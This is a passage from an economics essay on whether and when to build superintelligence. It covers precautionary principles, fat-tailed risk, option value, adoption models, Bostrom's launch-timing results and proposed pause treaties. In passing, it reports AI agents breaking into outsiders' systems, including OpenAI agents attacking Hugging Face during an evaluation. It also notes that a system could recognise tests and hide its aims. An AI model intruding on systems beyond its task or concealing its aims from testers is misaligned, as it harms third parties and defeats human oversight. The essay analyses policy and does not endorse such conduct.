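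Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue for strict precaution because anyone who keeps taking a risk of ruin, however small, will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They also measure harm by how long it lasts, so they count the harm of extinction, which lasts forever, as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain could make up for the risk.

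Taleb and colleagues would apply this reasoning only to harms that can spread worldwide and are irreversible. They think genetically modified crops pose this kind of risk, but small amounts of nuclear power do not, because an accident would stay local. A superintelligence that could copy itself onto computers everywhere would pose it too. Taleb and colleagues add that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

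Repeated small risks add up to certain ruin only if the risk stays high enough and each exposure is independent of the others. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every generation of AI, the total never reaches 2%. Or there might be a 1% chance that the training method is fatal from the start, and otherwise no danger. Surviving the first generation would then mean that the other 49 were safe. The 39.5% could also be too low, because later systems will be more capable and might be more dangerous.

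The assumption of infinite harm is harder to defend, because humanity would not last forever in any case. If other dangers brought a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, its expected future would be a million years, which is long but finite. Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare options that both carry some risk of such a loss. Suppose superintelligence could prevent an engineered pandemic that might otherwise kill everyone. Building it and not building it would then both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation could not rank them.

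Expected utility can account for ruin without infinite values if the planner counts the loss of the whole future as part of the harm each risk could cause, as Jones's planner does. The mistake is to add up the gains from 50 releases as if a failure in the tenth would leave the gains from the later 40 intact.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how in a result he called the dismal theorem. He assumed that people are averse to risk however poor they become, and that consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero. He also assumed that people must use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, and that nothing they knew beforehand rules out a very wide spread.

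The unknown spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. If outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster knows its spread, a result more than five standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If the forecaster has to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700, because the true spread may be larger than the estimate. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it, and there are no observations of superintelligence yet.

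The table shows how a fat tail affects the expected loss when the risk aversion coefficient, γ, is 3. The probabilities are invented. If consumption falls to a fraction c of today's level, the loss of utility is (1/c² − 1)/2.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Thin-tail probability | Probability × loss | Fat-tail probability | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.5 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
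| 1% | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00005 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 50 million | 1 in 100 quadrillion | almost 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

With the thin tail, the total expected loss levels off at about 0.55. With the fat tail, it grows without limit as the table continues, because each disaster is a hundred times worse than the one above it but only ten times less likely. Weitzman proved that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption also grows without limit, for the same reason. Taken literally, his theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger even slightly.

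Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, thinks this implication shows that something is wrong with the assumptions. By the same reasoning, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were far below one in a trillion. He also points out that a fat tail has this implication only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

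Nordhaus estimated how fat real tails are from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Many of the worst falls came from wars and turmoil in commodity prices. His estimates varied, but in a typical case, a disaster that left a tenth as much output as another was about a thousand times less likely. In the table, it would be only a hundred times worse, so the expected loss would stay finite. An infinite expected loss would require γ to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

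This evidence is less reassuring about superintelligence, because every country in the data survived its disaster and most could still trade with others or get help from them. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention to extreme events. He also notes that such events should not affect a decision if no policy could prevent them. That exception does not apply to superintelligence, because people can prevent its dangers by not building it.

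Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, rejects the assumption that losses can grow without limit. Having nothing to consume usually means death, and people place a very high but finite value on avoiding death. If the value of extra consumption has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail.

If the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising once losses are severe enough, a fat-tailed forecast does not always make a stronger case for precaution than a thin-tailed one. Pindyck compares two such forecasts of global warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. In his simple model, warming of 5°C destroys five-sixths of consumption. If the value of an extra unit stops rising at that point, his formulas give an expected value of 10.4 times today's under the thin-tailed forecast and 7.9 times under the fat-tailed one, because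 the thin-tailed forecast makes moderately severe warming more likely. If the value keeps rising until warming reaches 20°C, the figures are 13 times for the thin tail and 21 times for the fat one.

Weitzman had expected this reply and capped losses in his own model, but he argued that the result then depends on a cap that nobody knows how to set. In the table's fat-tailed example, the expected loss is about 67 with a cap of one million and about 1,670 with a cap of one billion. For superintelligence, extinction is a natural cap if nothing could be worse. The theorem then no longer applies, but people still have to decide how bad extinction is.

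Pindyck also raises a practical problem for anyone who wants to avoid catastrophe at any cost. If there were 12 possible catastrophes and society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each one, avoiding them all would take 120% of its income. A government that spent everything on AI safety would have nothing left for preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if the victim refuses. Suppose the victim gives the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, and the stranger says a quadrillion people will die. The expected number of deaths from refusing is 1,000, so someone who maximises expected value has to pay. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number. Philosophers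 use the term fanaticism for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide in this way.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem does not depend on calculating expected values. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

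Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for a tiny enough chance of something much better.
- A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse an unlimited increase in the prize in order to avoid a very slight fall in its probability.
- An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

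The devil's customer can avoid recklessness by deciding that extra years eventually add almost nothing, which is timid. Jones's ceiling on the utility of a year of life has a similar effect for wealth. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that suffering works this way, because another year of misery seems as bad as the one before. So someone who fears that AI could cause vast suffering would find it harder to put a limit on the possible loss. Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. But people who ignored every 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction would have a 63% chance of going extinct by the time they had taken 10,000 of them.

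Expert estimates of AI risk are too high to count as very small probabilities. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and even the more sceptical superforecasters put extinction at 0.38%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. It adds that governments already require strict safety measures in the nuclear industry and other fields against risks hundreds of times less likely. Even a 0.01% risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

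These estimates are unreliable, and someone might reasonably believe the true risk is far lower. If the risk were one in a trillion, and the case for stopping depended on 10³⁰ people who might live in the future, the argument would resemble Pascal's mugging. Estimates of the gains can have the same problem, since even a one-in-a-million chance of Korinek's highest figure, $71 quadrillion, has an expected value of $71 billion.

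### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions, which differ mainly in what they require people to do when the evidence is uncertain. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Governments may therefore act before they have proof, but they still have to consider what the measures cost.

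*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI experts' alarm is enough to meet the Rio threshold. It compares their position with that of small island states, which said in the climate negotiations of the 1990s that they could not wait for conclusive proof because the proof might kill them. This is a good argument for compulsory testing or safety research, but it does not by itself justify a ban, which might not be cost-effective.

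The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Taleb and colleagues would forbid an action that might cause global ruin unless we were nearly certain it was safe. No developer could meet that standard for superintelligence today.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a position between these two in 2006. He proposed using maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the dangers must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that other defenders of precaution set similar thresholds to exclude fanciful disasters.

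Superintelligence meets some of these conditions better than others. Estimates of the danger differ too widely for anyone to have a reliable probability, but a government that trusted a range of 1% to 10% would have useful information that maximin leaves out. The danger is also realistic enough to take seriously, since AI agents have already broken into outsiders' systems while pursuing ordinary goals. Sceptics could accept that break-ins are realistic, though, without accepting that extinction is.

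Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome of building superintelligence, though a world without superintelligence could also end in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In Jones's model with γ = 2, extra wealth adds little to the life of someone who is already rich. But a person with a fatal disease could care a great deal about a cure, and a poor person about an income ten times as large. People who think safer AI could eventually provide the same benefits have less to lose by being cautious, so whether the condition holds depends partly on how long they would have to wait.

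Some philosophers doubt that Gardiner found the right basis for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the precautions people take in navigation match our intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution as a way of avoiding risk, which can apply even when the probabilities are known. A cautious government might square the chance of success before using it to weight the outcomes. If success were worth 150, catastrophe 0 and the present world 100, ordinary expected utility would allow a risk of catastrophe of up to 33%. Squaring would lower the limit to about 18%.

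The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong principle but has proposed a version for catastrophes, under which governments should take extreme worst cases seriously, even unlikely ones, and be willing to pay something extra to insure against them. When the probabilities are unknown, he says, governments may have reason to eliminate the worst case if this does not cost too much or create comparable dangers. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he mentions AI as a possible example and warns against maximin if it would impose high costs and risks, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain new risks.

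The worst case for superintelligence is the kind Sunstein has in mind, but all of his warnings would apply to a permanent ban. It would be expensive, it could rule out cures, and Scher and colleagues admit that even the temporary ban they propose could open some routes to authoritarian rule. His version therefore supports safety spending and temporary limits more clearly than it supports never building superintelligence.

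### Precaution against doing without

Critics object that the strong principle, if it covers any serious harm, forbids both building superintelligence and refusing to build it. A government that refused would also be taking a grave risk, because superintelligence might save many people who would otherwise die.

Taleb and colleagues faced this objection over genetically modified crops, which supporters said could prevent famine. They replied that this argument was like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, especially when there were other ways to feed people. Their reply is strongest when a safer alternative exists, and existing AI may be able to find some of the cures that people want from superintelligence. Patients whose diseases only a superintelligence could cure would have no such alternative.

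A defender can also limit the principle to losses that humanity could never recover from, which leaves out ordinary deaths. With this limit, the defender can answer the objection about cures but not the one about protection, because superintelligence might prevent an extinction from another cause.

In that case both options have the same worst outcome, and we can't tell which is more cautious without some idea of the probabilities. If the other dangers amount to one chance in 3,000 a year, as in one example from the previous section, they would take about 150 years to add up to a 5% risk. Someone who feared a 5% risk from superintelligence would then have many decades to make it safer. If an engineered pandemic were much more likely than that, building sooner could be the cautious choice.

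### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed putting the burden of proof on the builders. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in".

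The rule is stricter than the Rio Declaration, because it forbids development by default and the signatories do not ask anyone to show that the ban would do more good than harm. It is less strict than maximin, which would forbid superintelligence in the earlier example whatever the evidence. It also does not restrict current AI tools, which the institute says could bring great gains in health and prosperity. That partly answers the objection about lost cures. The second condition concerns consent, so even a project that every scientist considered safe would need the public's support.

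Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The signatures and polling show that many people want the rule, but they are not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

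Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the Statement as too vague to turn into policy. The Statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how safe is safe enough, or who decides. On any reasonable reading there is no consensus today, because AI researchers plainly disagree about the danger. The vagueness would matter if most experts came to think a particular design was safe but a large minority still disagreed.

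The rule could also be impossible to satisfy. Scientists might not agree that a superintelligence is safe until they have studied one, which the prohibition would prevent. Supporters can reply that engineers often establish safety through theory and tests on smaller systems. But those results may not carry over to a system that can outwit its testers, so the ban could last for decades. Supporters who think the danger is high would see that as a reason to keep the ban until the science improves.

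Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that would put the prohibition into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would monitor training above 10²². The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and have inspectors oversee any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took more operations than the limit allows, so the treaty would stop developers from training many models that are far short of superintelligence.

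Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

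## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A government that forbids superintelligence this year can still allow it next year, but it may never be able to reverse a decision to allow it. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Waiting also delays the gains, and some people die before they can share in them.

Two papers from 1974 explained why irreversible choices need special treatment. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that a planner can either develop or preserve. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, after learning more about what it is worth in its natural state, but one who has already developed it cannot use that knowledge. Someone who compares only the average benefits of the two uses ignores this difference and develops too much land, even if they do not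 mind risk. Claude Henry independently showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. An irreversible choice can still be right, but the planner has to subtract the value of the lost option from its benefits.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will permanently rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, the expected profit from building today is $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $773 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, although building today would be profitable. The same reasoning applies to an AI company about to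 sign a 20-year lease for computing power, even if its systems are perfectly safe.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose that building a superintelligence is worth 100 if it is safe and costs 1,000 if it is not, and that the chance that it is safe is 95%. Building now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

If the government waits a year, the gain from a safe system falls to 90, but research may reveal the danger in time to cancel the project. If the research is certain to reveal any danger, the government builds only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the research reveals nothing and the government builds anyway, waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. The difference of 50 is the value of perfect information.

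If the warning works with probability q, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50q. This is more than 45 when q is above 19%, so the government should wait even for research that would miss four dangers out of five.

The 19% figure is for research that never mistakes a safe system for a dangerous one. If the research detects half of all dangerous systems but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, waiting is worth about 52, which is still better than building now. If it wrongly flagged more than about 18% of safe systems, building now would be better.

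The case for waiting also depends on how likely the danger is.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Value of building now | Value of waiting for a perfect warning | How often the warning must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 89.1 | More than 99% |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | More than 19% |
| 10% | −10 | 81 | More than 19% |

In the bottom row, building now is worse than never building, so waiting is the best choice if it is worth more than zero. In the top row, there is almost no reason to wait, because the danger is small and a year's delay reduces the gain by a tenth. But if the delay reduced the gain only from 100 to 99, a warning that worked 10% of the time would be enough to justify waiting. This smaller loss may be the more realistic assumption for a technology whose benefits would last for centuries.

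Waiting for information is valuable in this way only if the information can change what happens. A company that would launch its system regardless of test results gains nothing by waiting for them, and a government's caution achieves little if a rival builds the same system anyway. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that warnings could also become less reliable during the wait.

### Learning as time passes

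*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors can go back to the old technology, but others can't and continue to suffer the damage. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, and each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

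In one numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If it does, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm, and then faster as people become more confident.

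The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table below applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to two rates of improvement for the new one.

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors adopt it | Half have adopted it | All have adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology starts earlier because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but it takes longer to spread through the whole economy. In this model, a more powerful technology does more damage when something goes wrong, so faster improvement makes being stuck with the technology worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them. The result depends on a disaster doing more harm than the technology does good. If the damage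 were smaller, faster improvement could be a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the technology's risks at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In the slower case, no sector adopts the technology for 18 years, yet a disaster still comes to seem less likely over that time. The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, which people could notice while the technology was still rare. It fits superintelligence less well, because a decade without a disaster would be poor evidence that superintelligence was safe to build if nobody had built it.

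### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, society decides how widely to use AI in each of two successive periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so it rises from zero with no use to 100% with full use.

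Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 per period at full use but also does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without a chance to learn, AI would be worth using only if the chance that it is harmful were below 25%. The table gives the best level of first-period use when people can learn from it.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they cannot |
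|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |

If people can stop using AI, they should try it everywhere at once, even at a 35% chance of harm, because what they learn justifies the expected loss in the first period. If they cannot stop, wider use still reveals the harm sooner but makes more of it permanent, so a partial trial is often best. At a 27% chance of harm, a trial is worthwhile even though AI would not be worth adopting without the chance to learn.

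Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, where a trial in a tenth of the economy might do about a tenth of the damage. A superintelligence that could copy itself might do all of its damage in the first trial and leave nobody alive to learn from it. In that case, his argument supports building and using weaker systems, if their failures resemble those of stronger ones. In July, for example, investigators were able to study how hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack. They could do this only because the company had built and run those agents.

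### A speed limit on new technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both from each increase in a technology's scale and from the passage of time. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back. The two kinds of learning can interact, because some side effects of a larger system may take years to appear. Suppose they take two years, and the company increases the scale tenfold every year. By the time it sees the harm from its first system, it is running one a hundred times as large.

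Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the government raises or leaves alone as evidence comes in. The company can do as it likes below the cap. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result when the government does not know what the company has learned or how much more the company stands to gain than everyone else.

The proof relies on the company being more willing than society to take risks. If such a company stops below the cap, it has either seen bad news or wants to be able to stop later, and society benefits from its caution too. The government therefore does not need to know the company's reasons, but it does need to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. It also has to choose the cap using its own estimates of the danger and the benefits, so people who disagree about those estimates will still disagree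 about the right speed.

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The current version of their paper dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack is compatible with their judgement, because it fell far short of a catastrophe and people learned from it. But survivable failures are only useful for deciding how fast to go if the next failure is likely to be survivable too.

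### How long to wait for a safer superintelligence

Bostrom asks when to launch a superintelligence if only the remaining lives of existing people count. In his simplest comparison, where the alternative is never launching, launching now is worth a risk of up to 97% if success gives people 1,400 more years of life, or up to 33% if it gives them 60.

He then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In this model, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1-in-1,400 chance after a successful one. Research lowers the risk of extinction by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting for the first year raises the chance of a successful launch by about 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but each of them loses only an 80% chance of a long life, so the loss is also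 about 2 points. The gain is slightly larger than the loss at first, and the best delay is about eight months.

In general, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the starting risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The delays below come from Bostrom's results, and the last column follows from the formula.

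| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

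The best delay is short when research is very fast, because the research soon removes most of the risk. It is often also short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful. The last column is more troubling than the delays, since it implies that people should accept a 69% risk of extinction if research lowers the risk by only 1% a year.

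Discounting future years makes waiting more attractive, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that people would gain. At a discount rate of 3%, the best delay for a 20% starting risk and 10% progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With a 50% starting risk and 1% progress, it rises from zero to 29 years. But Bostrom also finds that if life after a successful launch would be twice as good, launching at once is best in both cases, even with discounting. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

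Bostrom's results depend heavily on his death rate. A 1-in-40 chance of dying each year gives the right life expectancy, but it also implies about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is lower because most people alive today are not yet old. At that real rate of about 0.8% a year, the best delay for a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is 6%. The best delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values could reasonably want to wait much longer than his table suggests.

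### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research would progress at a steady rate. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can work only on theory and weaker systems. Once developers have a system ready to launch, researchers can study it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after that point, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

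With these figures, a starting risk of 20% falls to about 10.5% in 16 months, but only to about 8% after another five years. In Bostrom's main version of this model, which includes discounting, the best pause is 16 months for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, less than four months for 5%, and more than six years for 80%.

It can be best to hurry until a system is ready to launch, then pause before launching it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, a system ready to launch is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and research lowers it by 5% a year in the meantime. If the decision-maker could skip those five years, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 16 months, and launch 3.7 years earlier than if development had taken its normal course with no pause.

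The plan depends on research being most productive at the end, and on the finished system being harmless while people study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. If keeping a superintelligence in the laboratory for 16 months carried a 5% risk of extinction, the pause would reduce the total risk from 20% to about 15%, rather than to the 10.5% expected if the system were harmless during that time. If the laboratory risk were above about 11%, the pause would make extinction more likely, and developers would have a strong reason to do more of the safety work before building the system.

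Researchers could also use the pause to test the system, and the best plan would then depend on the results. In another version of Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing extinction. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk about half the time, and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time. These tests would expose most of the very dangerous systems but would barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They would be even less useful if the system could recognise a test and hide its aims.

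### Leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics object to the paper's person-affecting premise, which is that only existing people matter. Combined with the assumption that superintelligence could give those people more than a thousand extra years of life, this premise makes a large gamble almost certain to look worthwhile.

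Bostrom acknowledges that other important factors would affect the best time to launch. In reply to critics, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also argued that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people in the distant future. His critics answered that governments do plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Caring less about future people is also very different from being indifferent to extinction.

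Even a modest concern for the future would change the results a good deal. In the table's case with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, people maximise their life expectancy by launching after 9.4 years, at a 19% risk of extinction, which gives them about 910 more years on average. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

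Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the protection it could offer against other threats, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose those threats carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction each year, a successful launch would end them, and safety work cuts the risk from launching by 10% a year. It would then be best to wait until the risk from launching fell below 1%, which would take about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%.

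Slower progress in reducing the risk would justify a riskier launch. If research lowered the risk by only 2% a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk reached about 5%. Binder similarly concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people should accept even more risk to save their own lives. Better safety techniques might therefore tempt them to launch sooner, so these techniques would not always make humanity safer.

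### Deaths during a delay

People who die during a delay cannot benefit from a later launch. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would result in about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many existing people, on average, as died because of it. The required reduction would be smaller if cures took years to reach patients, if superintelligence could not cure everything, or if future generations counted.

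Waiting mainly harms the old and the sick. A healthy 20-year-old already has about the death rate that Bostrom assumes superintelligence would give everyone, so a year's delay does them almost no harm. If safety work cut the risk from launching by 10% each year, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would be best off if the launch happened once that risk fell to about 36%. Bostrom argues that poor people also have more to gain from an early launch, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should accept a shorter delay.

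Medical progress that does not need superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available within five years, that reduces age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would then harm people less than waiting 10 years does at today's death rates. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing, including research that uses existing AI.

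### Pauses that nobody can end or repeat

A government might be able to pause AI development only once. If it pauses too early, before researchers have systems worth studying, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. In terms of the earlier example, the government would have accepted the drawbacks of waiting in a year when a warning was unlikely, and lost the chance to wait later. However, it cannot be sure of recognising the best moment to pause, and pausing too late is useless.

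A pause may also make later progress more abrupt. Better algorithms currently make models about three times as efficient each year. If a government stopped large training runs for two years but research on algorithms continued, developers could afterwards do about nine times as much with the same computers. They might then jump to much stronger systems without the experience of using the ones in between. A ban that also covered this research would reduce the problem but require much more intrusive enforcement.

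The opposite danger is that the pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, the risk of launching is immediate and the benefits still seem far away. The decision might also always fall to people healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases, but that a single dominant government or an international body could postpone the launch indefinitely. The agencies enforcing a ban could also become a tool for authoritarian rule, which might make the ban harder to lift.

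A ban that lasts too long is easier to reverse than extinction, because later generations could lift it. But lifting it would not help people who had died in the meantime, and a permanent ban that deprived humanity of most of its prospects would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. A fixed end date makes a permanent ban less likely, but it allows training to resume before anyone has solved the safety problem.

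## Private gains, shared losses and competition

The planners in Jones's and Bostrom's models count what happens to everyone. An investor who counts only their own money can reasonably ignore extinction, even if they think it is likely. Companies and governments that race each other can end up acting as if they ignored it too, although a catastrophe would also kill the people who run them.

### Why extinction can drop out of an investor's sums

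Suppose someone has $10,000 to put into AI shares or bonds for ten years. If humanity survives, the shares will be worth $16,000 or $8,000, with equal probability, and the bonds will be worth $11,000. If humanity goes extinct, both are worth nothing. With a chance of extinction p, the expected values are

shares: (1 − p) × $12,000

bonds: (1 − p) × $11,000.

The shares are the better choice whether p is 1% or 50%. The investor's own death doesn't change this, because it is equally bad and equally likely with either portfolio. The argument assumes that $10,000 is too little to change p.

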